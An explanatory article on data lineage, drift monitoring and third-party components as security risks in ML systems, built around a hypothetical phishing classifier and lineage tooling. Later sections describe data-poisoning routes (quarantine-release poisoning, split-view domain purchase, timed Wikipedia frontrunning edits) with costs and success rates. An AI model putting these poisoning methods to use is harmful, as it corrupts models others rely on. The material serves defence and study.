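# Data lineage, drift monitoring and third-party components as security risk factors in deployed machine-learning systems

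## What the three risk factors are

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The programmer chooses a training procedure and runs it on a collection of examples, called the training data. This produces a model, which consists of a file of numbers and the code that uses them to turn new inputs into outputs such as labels or scores. A model is deployed when an organisation uses it on real inputs. Its security then depends on the usual server protections, such as passwords and firewalls, but also on where the training examples came from, whether the world still resembles those examples, and how far the organisation can trust software and model files that other people wrote.

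Security assessors count weaknesses in data lineage, drift monitoring and third-party components as risk factors, which are properties of a system or its surroundings that affect their estimate of how likely or how harmful a security failure is. Data lineage is the path data takes from its sources through each transformation to a trained model, and the risk arises when nobody has recorded that path. Drift is a change, after training, in the inputs a model receives or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. Operators can miss it if they don't run a drift monitor, which compares live data or outputs with a reference and raises an alert when they differ enough. A third-party component is any library, server, container, model file or service in the system that its operator did not write. It may have a flaw that an attacker can use, or an attacker may already have put malicious code in it.

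### From collection to retraining

A hypothetical mail provider uses a classifier to detect phishing, fraudulent messages that pose as a bank or employer to steal passwords. The classifier scores every incoming message, and those above a set score go to quarantine. Engineers retrain it every week on data from three sources: messages that users report as phishing or release from quarantine, a feed of malicious web addresses (URLs) bought from a security company, and a public research corpus of old emails already labeled as phishing or legitimate. The provider's staff wrote almost none of the open-source software that serves the model.

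When the provider collects data, then, it takes in other people's judgements. It did not see who pressed the button, how the security company decided that an address was malicious, or what the compilers of the corpus discarded. Data provenance, the starting point of the lineage, is where data came from and who supplied it. In a paper on machine-learning supply chains from around 2022, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) says that those responsible for a system should also know how people transformed the data and whether hostile actors had a chance to access or alter it at any point.

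That last point matters because of poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. A fraudster can poison the phishing classifier without breaking into anything. He can open mail accounts, send his own messages to them, and release each one from quarantine as a false alarm. ODNI observes that some machine-learning pipelines give malicious actors legitimate access to training data by design, and a public report button is a clear example.

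Scripts then prepare the data by removing duplicates, stripping out signatures, turning text into numbers and merging the three sources into one table. Lineage is easy to lose at this stage. Unless somebody keeps a column for the source, a row looks the same after the merge whether it came from a user, the paid feed or the corpus. A lineage record is the stored documentation of the data's path, written by people or captured by software, and it is of little use unless it covers these intermediate steps.

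Training then compresses the table into the model, and engineers can't simply read the rows back from the model file. The data-platform company Databricks notes in version 2.0 of its *AI Security Framework* that it is often impossible to "untrain" a model. If some rows turn out to be bad, the usual remedy is to retrain without them, so engineers must know which rows to remove.

Third-party code also enters at this stage. The provider's training script calls a machine-learning library, which calls other libraries. A package that software needs to run is called a dependency, and dependencies can have their own dependencies, so a team that chose a few packages may be running many more. Teams often download a model as well, because training one from scratch takes more data and computing power than they have. If the mail provider adjusted somebody else's language model on its own mail, the downloaded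 model would be a third-party component, and its lineage would include data the provider had never seen.

Engineers package the model file and its supporting software in a container, a bundle that runs the same way on different machines. The central program in it is the inference server, which loads the model, receives requests over the network, runs the model on them and returns the answers. Inference servers have bugs like any other server. When someone reports a security flaw in a widely used program, the flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. A publicly recorded flaw is called a known vulnerability. An attacker might use a serious one in the inference server to change the classifier's answers, read the mail that passes through it, or take over the machine.

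Once the classifier is serving, the model stays fixed for a week at a time and the mail does not. Databricks distinguishes several sorts of drift, and all of them are easy to picture here:

- Fraudsters stop sending links and start sending QR codes, so the inputs change. Databricks calls this data drift.
- A request to log in at an unfamiliar address was nearly always fraud, until a customer's employer merged with another firm and moved everybody to a new login page. The message looks the same and the right answer is different. Databricks uses the term concept drift for changes in the thing a model has to predict.
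- An engineer upgrades the program that splits messages into headers and body, and some fields now reach the model in another format. The mail itself has not changed at all. This is an upstream data change.

A drift monitor would compare this week's messages or scores with those from a reference window, an earlier period the operator chose as the standard.

At the end of the week, the user reports go back into training. This is a retraining loop, the repeated use of data collected in operation to update the deployed model, so the provider never finishes with any of the earlier stages. Each week's data has a new history, and the package versions may have changed too. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies advise operators to verify and validate again whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and to hold that feedback to the same security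 standards as the original training data. The mail provider would have to check user reports as carefully as a dataset it had bought, which is a lot of work to repeat every week.

### Risk in NIST's vocabulary

The term "risk factor" has a settled meaning in computer security, older than the current interest in machine learning. It comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Special Publication 800-30 dates in its present revision from 2012. In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, risk factors are the characteristics that an assessor feeds into a risk model to determine a level of risk. The typical ones are these:

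| Term | Meaning for NIST | In the phishing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system | A gang releases its own messages from quarantine to poison next week's training data |
| Vulnerability | A weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit | The inference server runs a version with a known flaw |
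| Predisposing condition | A condition that raises or lowers the chance that a threat event, once under way, ends in harm | Any account holder's reports go into weekly retraining |
| Likelihood | The chance that the event starts or occurs, combined with the chance that it then does harm | The gang tries this within the year, and the model shifts enough to let its messages through |
| Impact | The size of the harm to expect | Stolen passwords, and whatever the thieves reach with them |

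Risk is typically a function of likelihood and impact. NIST lets each organisation decide how to combine the two values, which is one reason scoring methods differ so much.

NIST's types of threat source include human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as well as attack. An assessor estimates the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intent, capability and choice of targets, and the likelihood of other threats from historical evidence or other data. The scheme can therefore cover drift that nobody caused on purpose. But NIST also ties a threat to unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or to denial of service, and a classifier whose performance merely declines meets none of these conditions. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, classify distributional shift, another name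 for drift, under safety and reserve the term "security" for intentional attack.

The phishing classifier is hard to place in that division because it is itself a security control. When it misses more messages, more fraud reaches the readers, whatever the cause. NIST's concept of an emergent vulnerability fits this case rather well. Such a vulnerability arises over time, as a system's surroundings change and controls that used to be adequate no longer are.

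### Missing evidence, missing detection and an exploitable flaw

NIST defines vulnerabilities broadly, including security controls that an organisation never applied as well as controls that are defective. An assessor could therefore classify a missing lineage record, a missing drift monitor and a faulty inference server all as vulnerabilities, although they affect the system in very different ways.

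Missing lineage records don't directly help an attacker, but they make it harder to recover from tampering. Suppose two mail providers have identical data and models, but only one kept lineage records. Their classifiers give every message the same score. Then the security company that supplies their URL feed announces that somebody tampered with it for nine days in March. The provider with records can look up which models used the affected rows, remove those rows and retrain. The other has to guess which rows were affected or discard far more than nine days of data.

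In NIST's terms, the gap in lineage records can raise the impact of a poisoning attack by slowing recovery, but much of its effect is to add uncertainty, because the assessor does not know whether bad data got in. NIST lists incomplete knowledge as a source of uncertainty in assessments and suggests that assessors can show it by giving a range instead of a single value. For an unrecorded dataset, I think it would be wrong to hide a wide range behind a single "high" or "medium". Complete records do not guarantee clean data either, since a provider can perfectly document a poisoned source.

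Without a drift monitor, the provider takes longer to detect changes in fraudsters' methods. A monitor does not prevent those changes, and a model without one may still work well for months. But a monitor may alert an engineer soon after QR codes start to replace links, whereas without one the first sign may be a customer who has lost money, and more messages get through in the meantime. The lack of a monitor therefore raises the chance that a change in the mail causes harm, and lets the harm continue for longer.

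A component vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit directly. It is the most concrete of the three risk factors because a CVE entry normally identifies the affected product and versions, which the provider can compare with what it has installed. The flaw does not always leave the provider open to attack, because the server may sit behind a firewall or the provider may never use the faulty function. A compromised release, by contrast, is a version of a legitimate package into which an attacker has put malicious code. The attacker does not need to find a way in, because the provider installs the code itself, possibly before anyone has published a warning.

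These weaknesses can also combine. Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in the inference server to reach the machine where the provider stores user reports, and changes some of the labels. The next retraining produces a model that lets the attacker's messages through, no monitor detects the change in scores, and when the engineers finally suspect something, they have no record of the original labels. NIST recommends analyzing how an attacker could use several vulnerabilities together rather than looking at each one separately.

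### Who names them

The 2025 joint guidance gives advice on data, mainly to organisations that already use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. NSA (2025) announced it on 22 May with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies examine the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Their table of the AI lifecycle lists the data supply chain as a concern at every stage from planning to operation, modified data from collection onwards, and drift only in the last two stages, when the system is in use.

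The first general recommendation from NSA and its partner agencies covers lineage, calling for the origins of data to be traced and its path through a system to be logged. The agencies define drift only by changes in the inputs, though one of the causes they list is a change in how inputs and outputs relate. They call the resulting decline natural and expected, but still treat it as a data security risk. Flaws in software components are outside the scope. Third-party models are included because of their training data, which the agencies want developers to certify contained no known compromised material.

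NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that agencies from eight countries published on 6 March 2026, has a separate chapter on software. It also covers data, models, hardware and outside services, so it comes closer to the full set. The agencies warn that AI systems often rely on many libraries and tools, and that even widely used ones can pose serious risks. They ask organisations to keep an SBOM, a machine-readable list of a system's software components, and an AI-BOM, which also lists its models and datasets. They give drift less attention than the 2025 guidance did, mentioning it alongside poisoning as something that periodic performance tests can reveal. They describe lineage tracking as a method still in development.

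Databricks lists all three among 62 technical risks: insufficient data lineage (number 1.6), model drift (5.2) and machine-learning supply chain vulnerabilities (7.3). Databricks sells a data platform, and it matches the risks to controls with links to its own product documentation, although it intends the controls for other companies' customers as well. It drew the risks from sources such as customers' questions, security reviews of their deployments, workshops and surveys, so the list is decent evidence of what worries people who run these systems but weak evidence of how often these problems occur.

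The entries are also narrower than their titles. Under 1.6, Databricks argues mostly from compliance. Regulators want companies to trace the data they use for AI, and automatic records save work during audits. Elsewhere in the list, Databricks recommends capturing lineage as a security control against data poisoning and compromised third-party datasets. Entry 7.3 covers the risk that an attacker tampers with the shared copy of a model that one company trains and others reuse. For the mail provider's inference server, the relevant entries would be 5.4, on malicious libraries, and 12.1, on the lack of vulnerability management. Entry 5.2 mostly defines the kinds of drift and notes at the end that clever attackers can exploit them to evade a system. A Databricks extension (2026) adds 35 risks for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human help, and brings the total to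 97.

Academic work also links lineage and drift to security. The security policy in *SecMLOps* (2026) requires a cryptographically signed record of training lineage for every deployed model, including the dataset versions and training settings. It also requires monitoring for drift and unusual patterns in predictions, because these might be signs of an attack in progress.

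## How data lineage is recorded and checked

The *SecMLOps* policy calls for a signed record of training lineage for every deployed model. People can contribute to this record by describing the dataset in prose, and software can log each operation on the data as it happens. The mail provider needs both, because a log may show that a script dropped 9,000 rows one week in March, but a person has to explain why those rows were worthless.

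### Documentation written by people

The best-known format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what each record represents, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the records, what the data is unsuitable for, and who will maintain it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed their data statements, also in 2018, for language datasets, so the statements cover who wrote or spoke the text and who annotated it. Engineers are more likely to come across a dataset card, the description at the front of a dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The card combines free text with fields that software can read, such as licence and language. A model card describes a model in the same way.

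For the provider's public corpus of old emails, a datasheet may be the only evidence of how the compilers decided which messages were phishing. They finished years before the provider downloaded the corpus, and no log of their work survives. NSA and its partner agencies list bad data statements, such as those with missing metadata, among the risks to AI data. They want operators to check that metadata is complete and consistent before training, and warn that an attacker who alters the metadata also puts the system at risk.

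Prose documentation such as a datasheet is not tied to a particular version of the data. Someone can correct 500 labels in the corpus without updating the datasheet, and a reader would have no way to tell. The documentation also depends on what its compilers remembered and were willing to admit.

### Lineage captured by software

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for histories of this kind. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds every history from three types of thing:

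- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a dataset.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. Each run of the mail provider's deduplication script is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software.

Relations connect them. The deduplication run *used* the raw file and *generated* the clean file, which *was derived from* the raw one. The run *was associated with* the engineer who started it, and the engineer *acted on behalf of* the provider.

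Because an entity has "fixed aspects", if a script overwrites a file called training.csv every Monday, each week's contents form a new entity. A record that gives only the file name could refer to any week's version. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge can count as one entity before the drive and another after it.

Derivation is also narrower than use. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painter has used that paint, but the painting does not derive from it. W3C leaves it to whoever writes the record to decide when one entity has influenced another. For the classifier, "the training run used this file" is a weaker claim than "the model derives from this row", since the training script may have filtered the row out. An assessor looking for the effects of bad data would do well to start with everything a run used and narrow it down from there.

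A PROV record is also a set of assertions, which may be false. According to the documentation for prov, a software library that implements the standard, two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both will be valid PROV. W3C provides a way to record the provenance of a PROV record itself, so a reader can at least find out who wrote it.

PROV defines concepts but does not specify when a data pipeline should record information. OpenLineage, an open-source standard for collecting lineage, specifies this timing. OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines three core entities. A job is a process that reads or writes data, a run is one execution of a job, and a dataset is usually a database table or an object in cloud storage. The pipeline software sends a message called an event when a run starts or finishes. The specification requires each run to have one START event and one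 COMPLETE, ABORT or FAIL event to record how it ended.

OpenLineage's *Example Lineage Events* include a job that reads a table of taxes and writes a table of unpaid ones. Its two events, put together, hold the following:

| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Type and time | START at 19:52 and COMPLETE at 20:52 on 28 December 2020 |
| Run | One long identifier, the same in both events |
| Job | `process_taxes`, in a group of jobs named `workshop` |
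| Input | The table `taxes` and the database that holds it |
| Output | The table `unpaid_taxes`, optionally with its column names and types |
| Producer | The address of the software that wrote the event |

Developers can attach further details, which OpenLineage calls facets. These can include the version of the job's source code, the database query it ran, the version of a dataset, and statistics such as row counts and the number of empty values. The facets in the *Object Model* do not include a hash of the data's contents, so if somebody changed a label from "phishing" to "legitimate", the row count would stay the same and the event would look normal. A team can define its own facet for the hash. It may also have to define one for the engineer's name, since none of the three core entities corresponds to PROV's agent.

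OpenLineage collects information about datasets from the jobs that run on them. If an administrator edits a table row by hand, no job runs, so there may be no event recording the change.

Lineage records can also show connections that don't exist. If a job reads two tables and writes two others, software that links every input to every output records four connections. Only two may be real, as when one job summarizes a customer table and, independently, an order table. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* handles this case by listing the sources of each output separately. If the mail provider's URL feed turned out to be bad, each false connection from it would send engineers to inspect a table that the feed had never touched. OpenLineage can also follow single columns through several transformations. To follow single rows, the provider would normally have to give each row its own identifier and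 keep it through every step.

### Hashes, signatures, logs and attestations

Lineage records are only useful as evidence if an attacker can't secretly change them or the data they describe. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can help reveal such changes. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If a file's hash today matches the one recorded on Monday, the file is the same as it was on Monday. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace both the file and its stored hash can make this check pass.

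NSA and its partners advise those who curate web datasets to attach a hash to all the raw data they reference. Users should recompute the hashes when they download the data and discard whatever doesn't match. This would work for the provider's public corpus, but it works badly for pages that a team newly crawls, because there is no trusted original to compare them with and legitimate pages change often.

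A digital signature links a file's hash to a signer. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A certificate authority, an organization that verifies identities, can confirm whose public key it is. A valid signature shows that whoever held the private key vouched for exactly this file. The agencies want the original data to be signed and every person who revises it to sign the revision. They recommend signature methods that would resist attack by a quantum computer.

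In an append-only log, software can add entries but can't edit or remove old ones. A simple way to make tampering visible is to compute a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *H* is the hash function and *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry. If somebody alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so the provider should leave a copy of the latest hash with someone the administrator does not control, such as an auditor. The log then shows that an entry existed when the auditor received the copy and that nobody has rewritten it since. NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger for changes to data so that no single party can alter the data undetected. They concede that operators may need to delete old material, which such a ledger makes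 difficult.

An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced. In-toto, an open-source framework, defines a common format for these statements. Each one contains the hash of the output file, the kind of claim, and the claim itself, such as which inputs and script produced the file. A project's owner can also specify which steps are required and whose key may sign each one. Verification software then checks that the file leaving one step has the same hash as the file entering the next.

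Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) ranks statements about how software was built by how hard they are to fake. At build level 1, the statement only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service has to sign it, and at level 3 the service must also keep the signing key away from the people whose code it runs. The levels describe software builds, so a team that applies them to a data pipeline is arguing by analogy. I think the analogy is fairly good, since a deduplication script and a compiler both turn input files into output files.

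In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its tool for signing finished models. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Someone who downloads the model can then check that the files are the ones the signer approved. The check gives no information about the training data, and a malicious release also passes if it was signed.

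### One batch of reports, step by step

In one week the mail provider takes in 50,000 rows, of which 38,000 are user reports and 12,000 come from the paid URL feed. Three scripts prepare them for training. H1, H2 and H3 are the hashes of the files the scripts write.

| Step | What happens to the data | What the script records |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The script gathers all 50,000 rows into one file | An identifier, source and arrival time for every row; the row count; H1 |
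| Deduplication | The script merges repeated messages, which leaves 41,000 rows | The input hash H1; the script's version; the identifiers of all rows merged into each remaining one; H2 |
| Labelling | The script marks each row as phishing or legitimate | The input hash H2; the rule or person behind each label; H3 |

Before it starts, each script compares the hash of its input file with the one in the previous record. The training script makes this check with H3 and adds the hash of the new model to its own record. Each script signs its record and sends a copy to an append-only log.

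The provider will need the list of merged identifiers to find every row that a bad source supplied. For example, four users and the URL feed might all supply the same message. If the feed later turned out to be bad and the record named only the first user, a search for the feed's rows would miss this one.

If an attacker gets into the storage system after deduplication and changes one row before labelling begins, the labelling script hashes its input, gets a value other than H2, and stops. NSA and its partners similarly say that if a training database fails its certificate check, the operator should abort the training run and audit the whole database.

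H2 covers the whole file, so engineers know that something changed but not which row. They can find the row quickly if the deduplication script also hashed each row, then combined the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one hash remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For 41,000 rows it has 16 levels of pairing, because 2¹⁶ (65,536) is the smallest power of two above 41,000. Engineers start at the top and follow the branch whose hash doesn't match at each level, so they reach the altered row in 16 steps instead of checking all 41,000.

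An attacker who can also edit the deduplication record can defeat the hash check by replacing H2 with the hash of his altered file. The signature check on the record still fails because he can't re-sign it without the private key. If he has stolen the key as well, both checks pass, and the change is detected only if someone compares the record with the log, which still holds the original H2.

All of these checks protect files between steps. If the attacker changes the deduplication script, he can alter the row before the script computes H2, and the hash, signature and log entry will all match the altered file. Engineers might notice that the script's version is not the approved one. Otherwise, to detect the change, they would have to run the approved script on the original 50,000 rows and compare the output's hash with H2.

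*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several systems that researchers have built to narrow this gap. AIBoMGen produces signed AI-BOMs during training, with hashes and in-toto attestations. Atlas records lineage using transparency logs (append-only logs that outsiders can inspect) and trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor that can supply evidence of which code ran there). Such hardware would make it much harder for an attacker to swap the script unnoticed, but it does not show whether the approved script is any good.

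None of this stops the fraudster who releases his own message from quarantine, because his row was already bad when it arrived. H1 shows that the row hasn't changed since, and the signature shows that the ingestion service signed it, but neither shows that the row was clean. NSA and its partners similarly note that content credentials, which are cryptographically protected details of a media file's origin and edits, do not let a reader determine whether the content is true. If somebody later becomes suspicious of the account, engineers can use the record to find every other row that came from that account.

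### How an assessor tests lineage

Lineage records can be incomplete even when a lineage tool is installed. The simplest measure of completeness is coverage, the share of training data with a recorded source. Suppose the classifier's full training table has 2 million rows: 1.4 million user reports, 400,000 entries from the feed and 200,000 emails from the public corpus. Coverage is 100% if any entry in the source column counts. It falls to 90% if the assessor asks for the source of each message, because the corpus rows give only the name of the corpus and not the mailbox each email came from.

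Coverage also counts entries that are wrong. An assessor can check for these by drawing a random sample and comparing each row with an independent source, such as mail-server logs or the feed supplier's own archive. If all 300 rows in a sample are correct, she can be 95% confident that the error rate across the table is below about 1%, but up to about 20,000 of its 2 million rows could still be wrong. Sampling works well for finding careless record-keeping, but it will probably miss a small, deliberate change.

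To trace a model back to the rows it was trained on, the assessor should start with the model file that is running. She hashes the file, finds the training run that produced it, and follows that run to the code version, the dataset version and finally the rows. The trail often breaks early. Somebody may have copied a model onto the server by hand, or the training record may name a table that has since changed. If each week's training starts from last week's model instead of from scratch, she has to trace every earlier week as well. If the provider started from somebody else's language model, its own records won't show how that model was trained.

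Tracing a row forward should produce a list of every model that used it, including experimental models and any that another team borrowed. The provider would need that list if somebody tampered with its URL feed. To test the tracing, an assessor can plant a harmless, distinctive message at ingestion and wait a few weeks. She then looks up where the message went in the lineage system and separately searches every stored dataset for its text. If the search finds it in ten datasets and the lineage system lists only seven, three are missing from the records. She still has to ask about indirect routes, such as whether a model trained on the row later supplied labels for another model, because a text search won't find those.

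The most demanding test is to rebuild a dataset from its record. The assessor reruns the recorded scripts on the recorded inputs and compares the hash of the result with the recorded hash. If the hashes match, that is strong evidence that the record is complete enough to work from. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, since writing the same rows in a different order or adding a fresh timestamp also changes the hash. Scripts therefore have to sort rows consistently and fix any random seeds. If the hashes still differ, the assessor can compare the two versions row by row to see whether the difference matters. The test is impossible if the provider has deleted the raw messages, which it may have had good reason to do because they are its customers' private mail.

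### How complete the documentation is

Researchers have mostly measured public documentation, because outsiders can't run these tests on a company's internal records. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal experts, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, it found that licence information was missing more than 70% of the time and that error rates exceeded 50%. A licence is among the easiest facts to record about a dataset, so harder facts are probably recorded less reliably. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), by Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou, examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads.

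More recent figures cover the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Two groups of indicators bear directly on lineage:

| Group | What it covers | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
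| Data acquisition (12 indicators) | How the company obtained its data, and the largest sources of each kind | 31% | 3 |
| Data properties (5 indicators) | Size, languages, subject areas, outside access, and whether outsiders could replicate the data | 15% | 8 |

IBM scored 100% for both data acquisition and data properties, so full disclosure is possible. AI21 Labs scored 92% for acquisition and 0% for properties, so a company can be open about where it got its data and still tell outsiders very little about what is in it. The replicability indicator comes closest to the rebuilding test. At most two of the 13 companies can have met it, because only IBM and Writer scored on more than one of the five data properties, and one of Writer's two points was for data size.

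The average score on the whole index was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. Part of that drop reflects changes to the index rather than greater secrecy, because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and 55 of the 100 were new. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The team researched another six companies from public sources. All the scores are for models that were the companies' flagships in May 2025, and any of the companies may have treated later models differently.

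A company with a low score may still have excellent lineage records that its lawyers won't let it publish. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to keep quiet about training data. Either way, the mail provider has to rely on whatever assurances the developer offers. It may learn more from suppliers that sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM found that these scored around five times as many points as the others on the resources behind a model, which include its training data.

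Erfan and colleagues measured documentation on a much larger scale. They collected 2.9 million public model records from Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. They ran an open-source tool from OWASP, a security non-profit, on each model. The tool gathers the information in the model's repository into an AI-BOM and scores how complete it is. Every AI-BOM had all the required fields, but meaningful descriptions and fields on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often missing or weak.

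The perfect result for required fields is weak evidence of good documentation, because those fields cover only the minimum needed to identify a model, and the researchers' tool generated the documents. The score measures only whether a field is filled in, so a publisher who names the wrong training dataset gets the same credit as one who names the right one. A field can also come out empty even though the developer gave the information in a paper that the tool did not read. The paper would help an engineer investigating one model, but not an automated check across hundreds.

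## What goes wrong when data cannot be traced

Many of the largest public datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, from which users download the images or pages. Publishers do this because storing billions of images costs too much, or because copyright and privacy rules restrict sharing copies. Someone who downloads the data two years later gets whatever the addresses return that day, and can't tell whether it matches what the publisher saw unless the publisher recorded a hash of each original.

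*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how little it would cost an attacker to exploit this gap. It also describes a second attack, on datasets that copy websites anyone can edit.

### Buying an address that a dataset still lists

The first attack is called split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different things at the same address. When a domain's owner lets the registration lapse, anyone can register the name and serve whatever they like from it. The attacker can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can pick domains whose captions suit the attack.

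Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets of this kind. They looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in every dataset, and of 0.79% in the most exposed one. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01%, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

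Older lists of image URLs contain more expired domains, but a new list can contain some too. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

The attack only reaches people who download a dataset after the attacker has bought expired domains that hosted its images. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. To screen out ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for these images. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.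 The researchers' servers returned a "not found" error, so nobody received bad data.

They also tested whether bought images would change a model. On their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained an image model on the result. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify a chosen picture worked 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

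### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead offers them full copies, called snapshots. At the time of the study, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment would rarely end up in a snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before it is copied. A volunteer then reverts the edit as usual, but it remains in the snapshot permanently.

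An attacker can time this because the software goes through the articles in a fixed order and at nearly the same speed each time. If *t*₀ is the start of the snapshot and *t*ᵢ the moment when the software reaches article *i*, then

*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ,prev − *t*₀,prev)

where "prev" marks the previous snapshot. An article that came up five hours into the last snapshot will come up about five hours into the next. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start times but not the time for each article. Carlini and colleagues estimated those from the edit history, by finding the last edits that got into a snapshot and the first that missed it.

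Most of the researchers' predictions of when an article would be copied were right to within about 30 minutes. They allowed a similar margin for error in the estimates themselves, and so assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy. About 32% of reverts took longer than that. The attack fails if a volunteer removes the edit before the article is copied, or if the edit is made after the copy. The researchers calculated that an attacker who timed edits to best balance these two risks could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot.

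The researchers made no edits, so this is an estimate from past behaviour, and they expected Wikipedia to block anyone who tried poisoning it on that scale. An attacker targeting a single article has an easier job because he can try again at every snapshot. Smaller editions are often more exposed because the snapshot software finishes them faster and more predictably. Of the 35 other languages in the analysis, 22 were easier to poison than English. The median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

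### Which control blocks which route

| Route | What the attacker controls | What blocks it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-view | A domain, for as long as he pays for it | A hash of each original, checked at download | Content that was already bad when the publisher hashed it |
| Frontrunning | A page, for minutes or hours | Random copying order, or a delay for review before release | Edits that reviewers overlook or accept |
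| Direct web crawl | Any page he owns | No close equivalent; developers can require that many sites agree | Claims planted on enough sites |

The hash check is the strongest of these controls, but it discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of CC3M, a 2018 set of 3.3 million captioned images, with what was online in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still available, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, even though resizing an image is enough to break the match. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of these images, but they offer little protection because an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the right perceptual hash.

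Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, because the false edit is part of the official snapshot and the snapshot's hash therefore matches. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 89.5% of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply its trusted moderators' corrections before release. That would raise the share of vandalism reverted in time to 90%, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

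After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six lists, including LAION-400M and CC3M, released SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged, but users have to choose to run it. Two older face datasets had come with hashes for years, yet of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Three large datasets that appeared later in 2023 had no hashes.

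Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out. In May 2025, NSA and its partners still called frontrunning and split-view attacks viable threats and urged collectors such as Wikipedia to randomise or delay their snapshots. They estimated that an effective split-view attack costs roughly $60 to $1,000. For crawled data, they suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, and they advise organisations that can't afford proper checks not to use such data for now.

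### How few poisoned documents are enough

Split-view and frontrunning poisoning get an attacker's material into a dataset. Whether that material changes the model depends on how much of it is needed, which researchers used to express as a share of the training data. By that measure, large language models should be fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training text is far more than one person could plant.

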